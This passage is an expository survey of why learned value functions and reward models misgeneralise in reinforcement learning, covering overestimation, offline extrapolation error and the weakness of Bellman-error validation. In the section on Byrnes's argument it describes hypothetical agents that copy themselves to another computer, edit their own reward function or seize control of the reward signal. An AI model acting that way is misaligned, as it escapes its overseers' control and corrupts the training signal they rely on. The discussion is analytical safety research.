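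They did not move the rewards as in the CoinRun test, so their results don't show that separate networks learn different proxies. The actor and critic in Langosco and colleagues' agents also shared a network, so much of the difference between them must have arisen in the layers above it. Still, the comparison makes it less surprising that one training run produced two different proxies.

*Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) describes a case where the critic needs information that the actor does not have. Suppose two equally common levels look identical at some point, but the policy goes on to earn an average of 10 in one and 2 in the other. A critic that can't tell the levels apart learns the average, 6. An action that would earn 3 in the second level has a true advantage of 1, but this critic makes it look like −3, so training discourages a good action. More data won't help, because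 6 is the correct average. Telling the critic which level it is in removes the error, and in a small simulated example this gave the advantages the correct signs. This extra information can't help when the two levels call for different actions and the actor can't tell them apart.

Inspecting a critic therefore doesn't reliably show what its actor will do. In CoinRun, someone reading the critic's estimates would have expected the agent to stop at the wall. The replications by Shah and colleagues and by Armstrong and colleagues tested only behaviour, so the evidence for this mismatch still comes mainly from the original experiment. A Q-learning agent couldn't show the same mismatch because it has no separate actor. Brown and Young list Q-learning agents among those to test next because their own experiments, like the CoinRun studies, used actor-critic methods.

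## Why acting on a value function enlarges its errors

A value function can have a small average error and still lead to very bad decisions, because its errors affect what the agent does and learns next. The agent compares the function's estimates to choose its actions, those actions determine which states it meets, and a bootstrapping algorithm turns the estimates into training targets. By contrast, an image classifier that mislabels one photograph in a hundred keeps making mistakes at about that rate, because its answers don't influence which photographs arrive next.

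### Picking the highest estimate

Suppose an agent can choose among ten actions, each worth 5, and its estimate of each one's value is independently either 4 or 6 with equal chance. The estimates are correct on average, so if the agent picked an action at random, its estimate for that action would be unbiased. But the agent picks the action with the highest estimate, which is 6 unless all ten are 4. That has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening, so the agent nearly always expects 6 and receives 5.

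The bias grows with the number of actions. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.56 on average with two actions, 1.54 with ten, 2.51 with 100 and 3.24 with 1,000. A robot that sets continuous forces at its joints has infinitely many actions, but similar actions tend to have similar errors, which limits the bias.

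An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value tends to favour actions it has little data on, because their estimates vary the most. This does no harm when all the actions are equally good, but otherwise it can lead the agent to pass over a better action that it has tested well. Suppose one well-tested action is worth 5 and is estimated at 5, while nine rarely tried actions are worth 4 and are each independently estimated at 2 or 6 with equal probability. At least one of the nine is estimated at 6 in 99.8% of cases, so the agent almost always chooses a worse action over the best one.

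Running every action in the data four times as often would halve the part of this bias that comes from chance. The extra runs would not help with an action that never appears in the data, because its estimate depends entirely on how the network generalises. Overfitting and misgeneralisation can both make the network overestimate an action's value, which can lead the agent to pick that action.

### Copying an error to earlier states

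In the five-cell column, episodes end in the top or bottom cell, and A, B and C are the cells between them. Entering the bottom cell earns 1, and γ = 0.9. As before, the log contains only downward moves, and the network assigns 3 to the untried move up from C. All other estimates are correct. The table shows two passes of Q-learning over the log.

| Move | True value | At the start | After one pass | After two passes |
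|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up from C (untried) | 0.81 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Down from C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Down from B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Down from A | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 2.43 |

All the logged rewards are correct, and after the second pass the TD error is 0 on every logged transition. Yet an agent that acts on these estimates moves down from B to C, then back up to B, and repeats this forever. It earns no reward, although every move in the log led towards the goal. The error in the estimates shrinks only by the discount factor at each step, so with γ = 0.99 more than a third of it would remain 100 steps away.

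With a neural network, the copied error can also feed back into its source. Suppose the shared weights keep the estimate for the untried move at 1.2 times the estimate for going down from B. Each update sets the estimate for going down from B to 0.9 times the estimate for the untried move. The shared weights then raise the untried move's estimate to 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 times its previous value. After 50 rounds, it has grown from 3 to about 141.

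Small errors also add up when no action is missing from the data. If fitting leaves every estimate 0.01 above its target, an estimate far from the end of the episode is too high by

0.01 × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = 0.01 / (1 − γ)

which is 1 when γ = 0.99. Seohong Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, measured this build-up with a simulated combination lock. The lock has a line of states with two actions in each. The right action moves the agent forward one state, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Every step costs 1 until the agent reaches the end. The researchers used data that covered the states and actions evenly, and locks of 256 to 4,096 states.

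They compared one-step targets with targets that add up 64 observed rewards before using an estimate, which reduces the number of copying steps by a factor of 64. The two methods had similar TD errors, but the one-step method had much larger value errors, and its performance fell faster as the lock grew longer. Its errors also increased with distance from the end, as the sum above predicts. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all. Since the data covered everything, the one-step method failed to fit the true values even where it had data, which is different from overfitting or misgeneralisation.

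### Moving away from the data

As a policy improves, it visits different states, and a value function's errors may be concentrated in those states. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, prove that such a shift can enlarge regression error even with unlimited data. They assume that no available function is perfect but one is never wrong by more than ε, and that no input is more than C times as likely in deployment as in training. Ordinary least-squares regression can then have an expected squared error of about Cε² in deployment, although the best available function would have at most ε².

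For example, let ε be 0.1 and C be 25. One function is wrong by 0.1 everywhere, so its squared error is 0.01. Another is exactly right on 96% of the training distribution and wrong by 0.5 on the other 4%, so its average squared error is 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01. If the second function's error on that 4% is even slightly smaller than 0.5, minimising squared error selects it over the first. If all deployment inputs then come from that 4%, its average squared error is about 0.25, or 25 times its average in training.

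Amortila and colleagues call this kind of shift adversarial because the theorem allows the worst possible deployment distribution. In reinforcement learning, the agent can cause such a shift itself, because following its value function will lead it to the states in the 4% if their values are overestimated. Amortila and colleagues also give a regression method that avoids the factor of C in this part of the error. It compares each candidate function with every other one, but only on inputs where the two clearly disagree. They write that the method does not appear computationally tractable.

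### Learning from a fixed log

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, introduced the term extrapolation error for the unrealistic values that an offline agent gives to unfamiliar actions. They trace it to several related causes. The log may lack the action, which leads to misgeneralisation. In a random environment, a limited log may also misrepresent how often an action leads to each next state, which is a form of overfitting because more data would correct it. Training also weights actions by how often they occur in the log, but the current policy may favour rare ones.

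The researchers tested an actor-critic algorithm on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using three kinds of data. The first was all of another agent's experience from a million steps of training with a lot of random noise in its actions. The second was the experience of an agent that was still learning, which they gave to a second agent as the first one collected it. The third was a million steps by a trained expert.

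The offline agents did much worse than the agents that had collected the data. With the expert's data, the offline agent soon preferred actions that the expert never took, its value estimates diverged and it failed to learn. Value estimates were also unstable in the first test, even though its data was diverse. The second test is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and the same data, yet the agent that acted did better in every trial and had stable value estimates. The data contained the results of that agent's mistakes, but not those of the agent that only watched.

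Fujimoto and colleagues prove that Q-learning from a fixed log, with values stored in a table, converges to the correct values for a different environment. In that environment, every action leads to each next state as often as it did in the log, and every untried action ends the episode with a reward equal to its initial estimate. The inflated values in the column are therefore correct for an environment where moving up from C ends the episode and gives a reward of 3.

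The problem also occurs with discrete actions. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested offline methods on several Atari games, where the agent chooses from a short list of moves. Existing methods did worse than both an ordinary online agent and the policy that had produced the data. The methods that performed best also had stable value estimates.

### How much of the trouble lies in the value function

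An offline agent may perform poorly because its value function is bad, or because its policy makes bad use of a good one. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Seohong Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) separated these causes by fitting value functions first and then deriving policies from them. The study varied the amount of data for each stage independently, in 15,488 training runs across eight environments.

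The method used to derive the policy often mattered more than the method used to fit the value function. On a simulated walking task, three ways of deriving a policy were compared using value functions fitted by the same method. Imitating the logged actions, with extra weight on those with a high advantage, gave an average score of 99. Sampling several actions from an imitation policy and taking the one with the highest Q-value gave 140. Adjusting the policy directly to increase Q-values, with a penalty for straying from the logged actions, gave 191. The main exception was a large maze with rare rewards and long, poor-quality trajectories, where the method used to fit the value function mattered more.

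The policy trained most directly to maximise the estimates did best, which may seem odd given what happened on Hopper. But the value functions in these experiments were trained without using estimates for untried actions, so errors in those estimates couldn't spread to them. The penalty also limited how far the policy could shift towards actions with overestimated values. The results suggest that a value function can be quite reliable under these two restrictions. This is consistent with the earlier failures, which occurred without them.

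The 2024 study also provides direct evidence that policies reach states outside their training data. The researchers let offline agents continue learning online and measured how far their actions were from an expert's. In many environments, this distance stayed the same on logged states, including held-out ones, and fell only on states the agents themselves visited. The distance on those visited states also best predicted performance. Agents generally performed better when trained on data from an expert whose actions included random noise than on cleaner data, because the noise led to a wider range of states.

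These distances measure the policy's errors rather than the value function's. When the researchers nudged each action towards a higher Q-value during testing, performance improved on many tasks. The value function must therefore have contained some useful information about unfamiliar states that the policy had not learned.

The 2025 study, by a group that included all four of these researchers, found that the value function becomes a serious obstacle in long tasks. The group collected up to a billion transitions for each of four simulated robot tasks, a thousand times the usual amount, and removed goals that might require generalisation beyond the data. None of four standard methods could solve all the tasks, and every method failed completely at arranging eight cubes. Using a network 35 times larger was still not enough. One of the methods improved greatly on many tasks when it added up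 several observed rewards before bootstrapping, with the same network and training objective.

The policy was part of the problem too. Some tasks, including the one with eight cubes, were very hard without a two-level policy, in which one level chooses intermediate goals and the other chooses actions to reach them. The two-level policy helped even when both levels learned by imitation, without a value function. The only method with some success on all four tasks shortened the chain of copied values and used a two-level policy.

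However, longer targets include the rewards that followed from the logged actions, so bad actions in the log bias them. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026) reports that on the combination lock, longer targets failed with corrupted data, while one-step targets accumulated error. The paper's method, which is designed to shorten the chain without this bias, had the lowest value error at every length tested. It also did better on robot tasks than several alternatives, including the Long-Horizon Q-Learning of Abraham and colleagues, especially on the hardest long tasks.

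### What online learning corrects

An agent that can act corrects an overestimate of an action's value by trying the action. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that extrapolation error may even help such an agent, since overestimating unknown actions leads it to explore them.

The correction can take several attempts. When the agent in the column first tries the move up from C, it gets no reward and arrives in B, where the copied error has already raised the estimate to 2.7. The new target is 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.43, which is still far too high. Suppose each update moves an estimate all the way to its target, and the agent updates the estimate for B after every attempt. Each attempt then multiplies the estimate for the move up by 0.81, so the agent needs six attempts before it prefers to go down.

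An underestimate may never be corrected. Suppose an agent correctly estimates one action's value at 5, but estimates another's at 4 when its true value is 8. If the agent always picks the action with the higher estimate, it will never try the better one, so it never gets the data that would correct the error. After long online training, the remaining errors will tend to be underestimates of actions the agent avoids.

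Random exploration helps if trying one neglected action is enough to reveal its benefit. An agent that picks at random among ten actions in 5% of its steps will try any particular neglected action about once in 200 visits. If the benefit appears only after three neglected actions in a row, the chance falls to one in 8 million. Experience in similar states can sometimes raise the neglected action's estimated value through the shared weights, but it can also lower it further.

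### Reward models that fail to train a new policy

A learned reward model can have the same problem, because a policy trained on it will learn behaviour that the model overrates. People can correct the model by judging the policy's behaviour, but their judgements cover only what that policy does. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a reward model that had worked well for one policy could train another.

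The researchers trained a policy, called the sampler, alongside a reward model. The sampler produced short clips of behaviour, a simulated judge compared pairs of clips using the true reward, and the reward model learned from these comparisons. The researchers then froze the reward model and used it to train a new policy, called the relearner, from random weights.

On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the researchers trained the sampler for different lengths of time, up to 8 million steps, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. Longer training raised the sampler's true return but lowered that of the 50 relearners trained for each setting. The researchers suggest that a well-trained sampler produces too few examples of poor behaviour. After 8 million steps, most clips had a high true reward, and few showed the transition from poor running to good running. A new policy starts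 out running badly, so it relies on the reward model where that model has the least data.

McKinney and colleagues call this overfitting to the high-reward region. If the reward model is accurate on new clips from the sampler, misgeneralisation is the better term.

A simpler experiment shows how a relearner can go wrong. The agent moves between two rooms and is rewarded for staying in the inner one. Samplers usually stayed there, so little of the data came from the outer room, and the reward model sometimes gave places in the outer room a higher reward than anywhere in the inner one. Some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the researchers averaged five reward models, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler, while the samplers performed about the same as before. Averaging five independent errors cuts their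 standard deviation by more than half, which also reduces the largest overestimate.

The researchers warn that their tasks are simple and that the same remedies may not work at a larger scale. They also found no significant effect of longer sampler training in the environments with tables. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports better results for a method that uses feedback to correct a flawed reward function. New policies trained on the corrected rewards performed almost as well as possible in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In glucose monitoring, however, performance got worse when the new policy trained for much longer than the policy used during the correction.

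For language models, the closest evidence comes from *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether reward models prefer correct answers to incorrect ones. The researchers used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers written by one language model. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the answers they chose. When the researchers used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO, the benchmark scores predicted the results much less well.

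Before PPO, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. PPO with reward models that came from the same family as the language model and had trained on similar prompts raised the average to about 60, even though those reward models' benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. The gains were much smaller when a reward model had a different starting model, and some of the highest-scoring reward models often gave no improvement. Weakening the penalty for departing from the original language model did not remove the difference.

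A likely explanation is that choosing among 16 answers leaves the language model unchanged, while PPO keeps moving it towards whatever the reward model scores highly. But the study did not train reward models alongside one policy and then reuse them on another, as McKinney and colleagues did. The study shows that a reward model's usefulness depends on the policy it trains, but does not establish whether false peaks in the reward caused the failures.

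### Byrnes's argument about new plans

In *The technical alignment problem* (2022, revised 2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes discusses future agents that invent plans and use a learned value function to decide which to carry out. He argues that many value functions will agree with all the rewards such an agent has received. An agent that lost reward whenever someone caught it lying, for example, may have learned a low value for lying or only for getting caught. The difference matters when the agent considers a plan unlike anything it has tried. Byrnes expects the value function to score the plan by matching pieces of it to familiar ideas, and says that new ideas are where it is "most out on a limb and prone to error".

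Picking the plan with the highest estimated value adds to the danger. If one new plan in 1,000 has a badly inflated estimate, an agent that compares 5,000 independent plans has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one such plan.

The reward arrives only after the agent has acted, which can be too late to correct an error. Byrnes gives the examples of an agent that copies itself to another computer or edits its own reward function in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). But in the discussion below the post, he wrote that goal misgeneralisation "usually corrects itself" when an agent keeps learning, except when the agent takes an action that can't be undone or deliberately avoids certain states.

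His example of avoidance is a person who refuses an addictive drug. The drug would produce a strong reward in the brain, but the person gives a low value to taking it and so never has the experience that would raise that value. Most people would call this a good decision. But a designer who wanted the agent to follow the reward would consider the low value a lasting underestimate, like the agent's estimate for a better action it never tries.

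One commenter thought Byrnes still gave misgeneralisation too little weight. The commenter expected a value function to learn a complicated proxy for reward that would go wrong in strange ways in situations far from its training. Byrnes replied that people have invented ice cream and video games, which were far from anything their ancestors experienced but do trigger innate rewards. The commenter answered that these cases are still close enough to ordinary experience for the reward to respond, but thought no innate reward would correct a wrong conclusion about whether a mind running on a computer matters as much as a human one. Byrnes disagreed, because he thinks some human rewards depend on what a person is thinking, so believing that a program is suffering could trigger one.

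Another commenter on the earlier post suggested that even new ideas may be combinations of familiar patterns, and that a mechanism for flagging unfamiliar inputs could help. Byrnes agreed that new thoughts are built from old pieces, but said that a value assembled from those pieces may not be what the designers wanted. The corridor example supports his point, since a coin in cell 3 is a new arrangement of familiar parts and the wall function still assigns it the wrong value.

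A third commenter was more optimistic that training on large datasets of human values would generalise from easy cases to hard ones. They wanted the value function to match the reward as closely as possible, even at some risk that the agent would tamper with its reward. Byrnes's post explains that this risk arises because a value function that predicted reward perfectly would give a very high value to a plan for taking control of the reward signal. Better generalisation would then make the agent more dangerous, because the fault would lie in the reward.

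These exchanges include no measurements, so they don't show how often new plans receive inflated values. How much the errors matter also depends on how many fall under Byrnes's two exceptions. In a video game, irreversible mistakes are rare because the episode restarts. An agent that manages money or operates machinery has no restart, so it may learn a plan's true value only after the plan has done permanent damage.

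## Why a validation split can miss misgeneralisation

Held-out data can reveal overfitting but often miss misgeneralisation, because they come from the training distribution, where a misgeneralising function is accurate. Researchers also can rarely measure the error they care about in a value function, even on held-out data.

### What the score estimates

Suppose each held-out case gives an error between 0 and 1, such as 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Let R̂ be the average error on n independent cases and R the expected error on the training distribution. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that the two are far apart:

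P( |R̂ − R| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

With n = 10,000, the right-hand side falls to 0.05 when t is about 0.014, so the score is within 0.014 of the training-distribution error with 95% confidence. This holds however complicated the function is, provided nobody used the held-out cases to train or choose the function.

Suppose the function is wrong about every input in a region that holds 0.1% of the training distribution. These mistakes add 0.001 to R, much less than the margin of 0.014. If a policy spends half its time in that region, the function's error in use is at least 0.5.

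About ten of the 10,000 held-out cases will come from the region, and the function will get all ten wrong. Someone who examined the region separately would notice the errors, but they would have to know where to look. A larger held-out set doesn't help much, because with a million cases the margin is still 0.0014, and a more exact average would not show that the remaining errors were all in one place.

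By the same arithmetic, if no input is more than B times as likely in deployment as in training, the deployment error is at most B × R. In the example B is 500, so guaranteeing a deployment error below 0.01 requires R to be below 0.00002. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 150,000 independent test cases with no mistakes. If deployment includes inputs that training never produces, no number of held-out cases can guarantee a low deployment error.

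### Equal scores and different behaviour

A simple epidemic model used by D'Amour and colleagues shows how functions with the same held-out score can make very different predictions elsewhere. The model has two unknowns, the rate β at which infected people transmit the disease and the number of days D for which they stay infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so data from this period determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 per day. But the first pair predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at once at the peak, and the second predicts about 4.5%. Setting aside some of the early days for validation can't show which pair is right.

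To see whether large networks have the same problem, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their random seeds. They tested the copies on ordinary held-out images and on the same images with simulated damage.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out images | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
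| Brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The fall in average accuracy could just mean that damaged images are harder. The last column shows underspecification, because the spread on pixelated images is more than 20 times the spread on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was also a poor predictor of its accuracy on damaged ones. A much larger network, first trained on 300 million other images, was more accurate on every test, but its copies still varied far more in accuracy on some kinds of damage than on ordinary images.

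D'Amour and colleagues' second case involves linear models that predict eye pressure from genes. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together in groups, so a model can use any one variant as a stand-in for its group. They built 1,000 models that used different stand-ins and fitted them to data from British people. The models did about equally well on held-out British data, but their accuracy varied widely on people the study classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.135. The stand-ins chosen by a standard method did slightly better than random ones on the British data and no better on the other group, so picking the model with the best held-out score would have done almost nothing to improve accuracy on the non-British group.

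### When held-out scores predict performance elsewhere

Held-out scores often predict performance under distribution shift. Every model lost accuracy on Recht and colleagues' new image test sets, but the models' ranking hardly changed. Researchers have found the same pattern on many benchmarks and call it "accuracy on the line". Some researchers took the pattern as a sign that networks seldom rely on features that fail on other data.

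Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that the correlation between held-out accuracy and accuracy on data from a new distribution often comes from averaging over different kinds of input. They trained 1,800 models to detect abnormalities in chest X-rays and tested them on 71,433 images from a hospital system not included in the training data. Overall, accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on the new images. They then searched for images on which the relation reversed, and found a subset of 55,000, about three quarters of the total, with a correlation of −0.60. Models with better held-out scores tended to do worse on this subset.

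Both correlations can hold at once if the better models gain enough on the remaining images. Suppose one model scores 70% on the large subset, which contains 77% of the images, and 40% on the rest, while a second scores 68% and 60%. The second model does worse on the large subset but better overall, scoring 66% compared with 63%.

A search through so many images might find a reversal by chance, so the researchers measured the correlation on models that they had not used in the search. The reversal remained. Using different architectures for the two groups of models changed its strength but did not remove it. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the most frequently misclassified images gave a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the result. The reversed subset ranged from about half of a collection of online comments to 6% of a set of drawings and photographs.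 The search needs correct labels for the new data, so nobody could use it to find the problem before deployment.

The kind of shift seems to matter most. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that popular benchmarks show the pattern because they lack shifts in which a misleading feature becomes harmful. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested algorithms for predicting a model's accuracy on shifted data, and the algorithms failed on datasets where some groups of examples had a strong misleading correlation between a feature and the label. When the researchers divided a dataset by category, so that the groups had no such correlation, five of the algorithms worked fairly well, with average rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.79.

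Overfitting can make the held-out score a worse guide to performance under distribution shift. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports experiments with coloured digits in which colour was a misleading clue to the label. Models that did better on the training distribution also did better under the shift when few labels were wrong, but did worse under it when many were. In a similar experiment with satellite images, the positive relation between the two scores returned when the researchers stopped training before the networks had fitted the wrong labels.

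These studies all concern classifiers, but they suggest when to distrust a value function's held-out score. A shift that makes every state somewhat harder to judge may leave the ranking of candidates unchanged. Moving the coin in the corridor is a harmful shift because it separates the proxy from the reward.

### How errors cancel in the Bellman equation

The true value of a state is usually unknown, so a value function's predictions usually can't be checked against labels the way a classifier's can. Researchers often measure the TD error or the Bellman error instead. In *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, Fujimoto and colleagues show that a value function can have a low Bellman error but a very high value error.

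Let Δ be the value error, so that Q(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) + Δ(s, a). Substituting this into the Bellman error, ε, gives

ε(s, a) = Q(s, a) − E[ r + γQ(s′, a′) ]

= Qπ(s, a) + Δ(s, a) − E[ r + γQπ(s′, a′) ] − γE[ Δ(s′, a′) ]

= Δ(s, a) − γE[ Δ(s′, a′) ]

The true values drop out because they satisfy the Bellman equation, leaving the value error at this step minus the discounted value error at the next step. Errors with the same sign therefore largely cancel.

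Two value functions can have the same mean absolute Bellman error even when one has 100 times the value error of the other. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the first function's estimates are all too high by 100. Its Bellman error is then 100 − 99 = 1 everywhere. The second function's estimates are each too high or too low by 1 at random, in an environment where each action has only one possible result. Its Bellman error has a magnitude of 0.01 when two successive estimates are wrong in the same direction and 1.99 when they aren't, which also averages 1. The mean squared Bellman error is lower for the first function, at 1 compared with 1.98, although its estimates are worse.

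An offset of 100 everywhere would make the function's forecasts of returns wrong, but it wouldn't change which action the agent prefers. Errors confined to one region are more dangerous, and they cancel nearly as well in the Bellman error. Suppose a function overvalues every state in some region by 100 and is correct elsewhere. A logged episode that enters the region and stays for 1,000 steps has one Bellman error of magnitude 99 on entry and 1,000 errors of magnitude 1 after that. The average is about 1.1, yet an agent that compares estimates will head for this region whenever it can.

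In the corridor, the cancellation can be exact. For example, suppose the coin is in cell 3, and the agent starts in cell 4 and follows the wall function to cell 10. The estimates for cells 4 and 5 are 5.31 and 5.90. Since 0.9 × 5.90 = 5.31 and the reward is 0, the TD error is 0. It is also 0 on each of the next five steps. The agent will earn no reward, so the true value of its policy is 0 in all these cells, and the value error grows from 5.31 in cell 4 to 10 in cell 10. A TD error of 10 appears only when the episode ends at the wall without a reward.

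If C is the average size of the Bellman error over the states and actions that the policy visits, weighted by discounting, Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the average size of the value error lies between

C / (1 + γ) and C / (1 − γ)

With C = 1 and γ = 0.99, the range is about 0.5 to 100. Both limits can be reached, so a Bellman error alone gives only a very rough idea of how accurate the values are.

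### One missing transition

The upper limit still offers some protection, because if the Bellman error is 0 at every state and action the policy will visit, the value error there must be 0 too. But this requires checking all of those states and actions, and some are often missing from a log.

The smallest example in the paper has two states, s₀ and s₁. There is one action, it leads from s₀ to s₁, and every reward is 0, so both true values are 0. The log contains the step from s₀ but no step from s₁. For any number C, a function can set

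Q(s₀) = C and Q(s₁) = C / γ

The Bellman error at s₀ is then C − γ × C/γ = 0. With γ = 0.9, for example, the estimates for s₀ and s₁ could be 90 and 100, or 9,000 and 10,000. Held-out copies of the logged step would also give an error of 0. A single step from s₁ would reveal the mistake. If that step ended the episode, the target would be 0 and the estimate of 100 would have a Bellman error of 100.

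The Bellman error can also be large where the value estimate is correct. If Q(s₀) is correctly 0 but Q(s₁) is −100, the Bellman error at s₀ is 90. A check that used only the logged step would reject this function and accept the one whose estimate for the logged state is wrong by 90.

Fujimoto and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever a log lacks a state-action pair that the policy may reach from the logged pairs. In the five-cell column, the inflated estimate for an untried move spread to earlier cells in the same way and left a TD error of 0 on every logged move.

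### Low Bellman error and inaccurate values in practice

To test how much this matters with real networks, Fujimoto and colleagues trained value functions for expert policies on five simulated robot tasks. The simulator and the policies were deterministic, so the TD error equalled the Bellman error, and the researchers could estimate the true values by running the policies.

They compared two methods based on the Bellman equation. Bellman residual minimisation changes the estimate and its target together to bring them closer. Fitted Q-evaluation holds the target fixed for a while and changes only the estimate, as ordinary bootstrapping with a delayed copy of the network does. The table gives results for two of the robots, with data from the expert and from its noisiest version. It reports the Bellman error as a mean square and the value error as a fraction of the average true value.

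| Robot and data | Residual minimisation: Bellman error | Residual minimisation: value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: Bellman error | Fitted Q-evaluation: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, expert | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| HalfCheetah, noisiest | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |
| Humanoid, expert | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Humanoid, noisiest | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

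On the noisiest Humanoid data, fitted Q-evaluation had nearly 7,000 times the Bellman error of residual minimisation but less than a sixth of its value error. Residual minimisation had a lower Bellman error on noisy data than on expert data, but its value estimates were much worse. These errors come from separate test data, so using Bellman error on a validation split to choose between the methods would have led to the wrong choice.

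Missing transitions can't be the only reason. Another experiment used a single complete episode of 1,000 steps as training data, so every transition that mattered was included. On HalfCheetah, residual minimisation had an average Bellman error of 0.41 and an average value error of 23.39. Regression on observed returns had an average Bellman error of 2.76 and an average value error of 2.75. The value errors from residual minimisation came in long runs with the same sign, which lets them cancel in the Bellman error.

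Fujimoto and colleagues attribute the advantage of fitted Q-evaluation to its fixed targets. Residual minimisation can reduce its error by moving the estimate for an unlogged action to agree with the preceding estimate, as in the two-state example. Fitted Q-evaluation can't do this directly, so it can benefit when the network generalises well to the unlogged action. It therefore depends on good generalisation during training, and its values also became less accurate on noisier data.

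### Noise in the squared TD error

Most environments are less predictable than these simulators. An action can then lead to several next states, and a log usually shows only one of them for each visit. Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, write out what this does to the score:

mean squared TD error = mean squared Bellman error + average variance of the target

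The target is r + γQ(s′, a′), so its variance depends on the function being tested. A function can score better because its estimates for the possible next states are too similar.

Suppose a state S leads to G or H with equal probability. Leaving G earns a reward of 10, leaving H earns 0, and both end the episode. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the true values of S, G and H are 4.5, 10 and 0. Another value function assigns them 4.5, 8 and 2.

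| Function | Squared TD error leaving S | Squared TD error leaving G or H | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 20.25 | 0 | 10.1 |
| Rival | 7.29 | 4 | 5.6 |

The rival scores better than the true values on the validation split, and would still do so with unlimited held-out data. The true values have a mean squared Bellman error of 0 and the rival has 2, but calculating this error requires the average target at each state. In a large problem, the log may contain only one visit to a state, which is too few to estimate that average reliably.

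One response is to estimate the average targets with a separate regression. *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* (2023) does this and argues that Bellman errors got a bad reputation partly because researchers estimated them badly. But the extra regression can also be wrong. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) limits the regression to a small set of possible targets. If the candidates are models of the environment, each one supplies a possible target, so the set includes the correct target whenever one of the models is correct.

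Van der Laan and colleagues avoid the regression by multiplying each TD error by the difference between two candidate functions at that state, then averaging the products. Because nothing is squared, the noise in the target averages out. In the example, the rival and the true function differ by 0 at S, −2 at G and 2 at H. The average product is 2 for the rival and 0 for the true function, which ranks them correctly. The full method compares each candidate with all the others, subtracts a penalty that grows with the size of the difference, and picks the candidate whose largest result is smallest.

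In their experiments, choosing a value function by squared TD error did worst of five methods in all four groups of tasks. In the main group, with a simulated hopping robot, the chosen function's forecast of a policy's return was wrong by 6.75 on average, compared with 1.78 for the new method. In a more varied group of 220 settings, the new method's average error was still 0.60 of the range between the best and worst policies' returns, compared with 0.73 for squared TD error. The error may have stayed large because few of the candidate functions were any good.

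The new method does not solve the problem of missing transitions. One version gives more weight to logged transitions that the policy would visit often, but no weighting can make up for transitions that aren't in the log. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) likewise found that a held-out Bellman criterion can rank candidates differently than value error does.

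### Why held-out TD error can still rank training runs

These results can be reconciled with those of Li and colleagues, who found that held-out TD error helped to identify the best of several training runs. The runs they compared used the same algorithm and learned from the same logged experience, so their errors probably cancelled to a similar degree. The simulator was also deterministic, so noise in the next state didn't distort the scores.

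Fujimoto and colleagues' own data support this explanation. When they compared value functions learned by the same algorithm and tested them on the expert's data, Bellman error and value error usually rose together. The correlations were 0.74 to 0.99 for residual minimisation. For fitted Q-evaluation, they were 0.72 to 0.81 on four robots but only 0.11 on Humanoid. The relation did not hold on data from a slightly noisy version of the expert, where the correlations were negative on all five robots for residual minimisation and ranged from −0.90 to 0.85 for fitted Q-evaluation.

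Li and colleagues also judged the runs by the return their policies earned, rather than by the accuracy of their value estimates. A policy depends on which action has the highest estimate, so the constant offset that barely changes Bellman error does not affect the return. Held-out TD error may therefore predict return better than it predicts value error, at least when no region is badly overvalued.

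Sharing data matters even for agents that use the same algorithm. TD errors tend to grow with the size of the rewards, so if each agent collected its own experience, the one that had learned least could have the lowest error. For this reason, Li and colleagues gave all the agents a common replay buffer when they used TD error to choose among them during training. The method still settled on an inferior agent in one task, acrobot-swingup.

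None of this helps to choose between the coin function and the wall function, because they have identical TD errors on every held-out transition from the training distribution.

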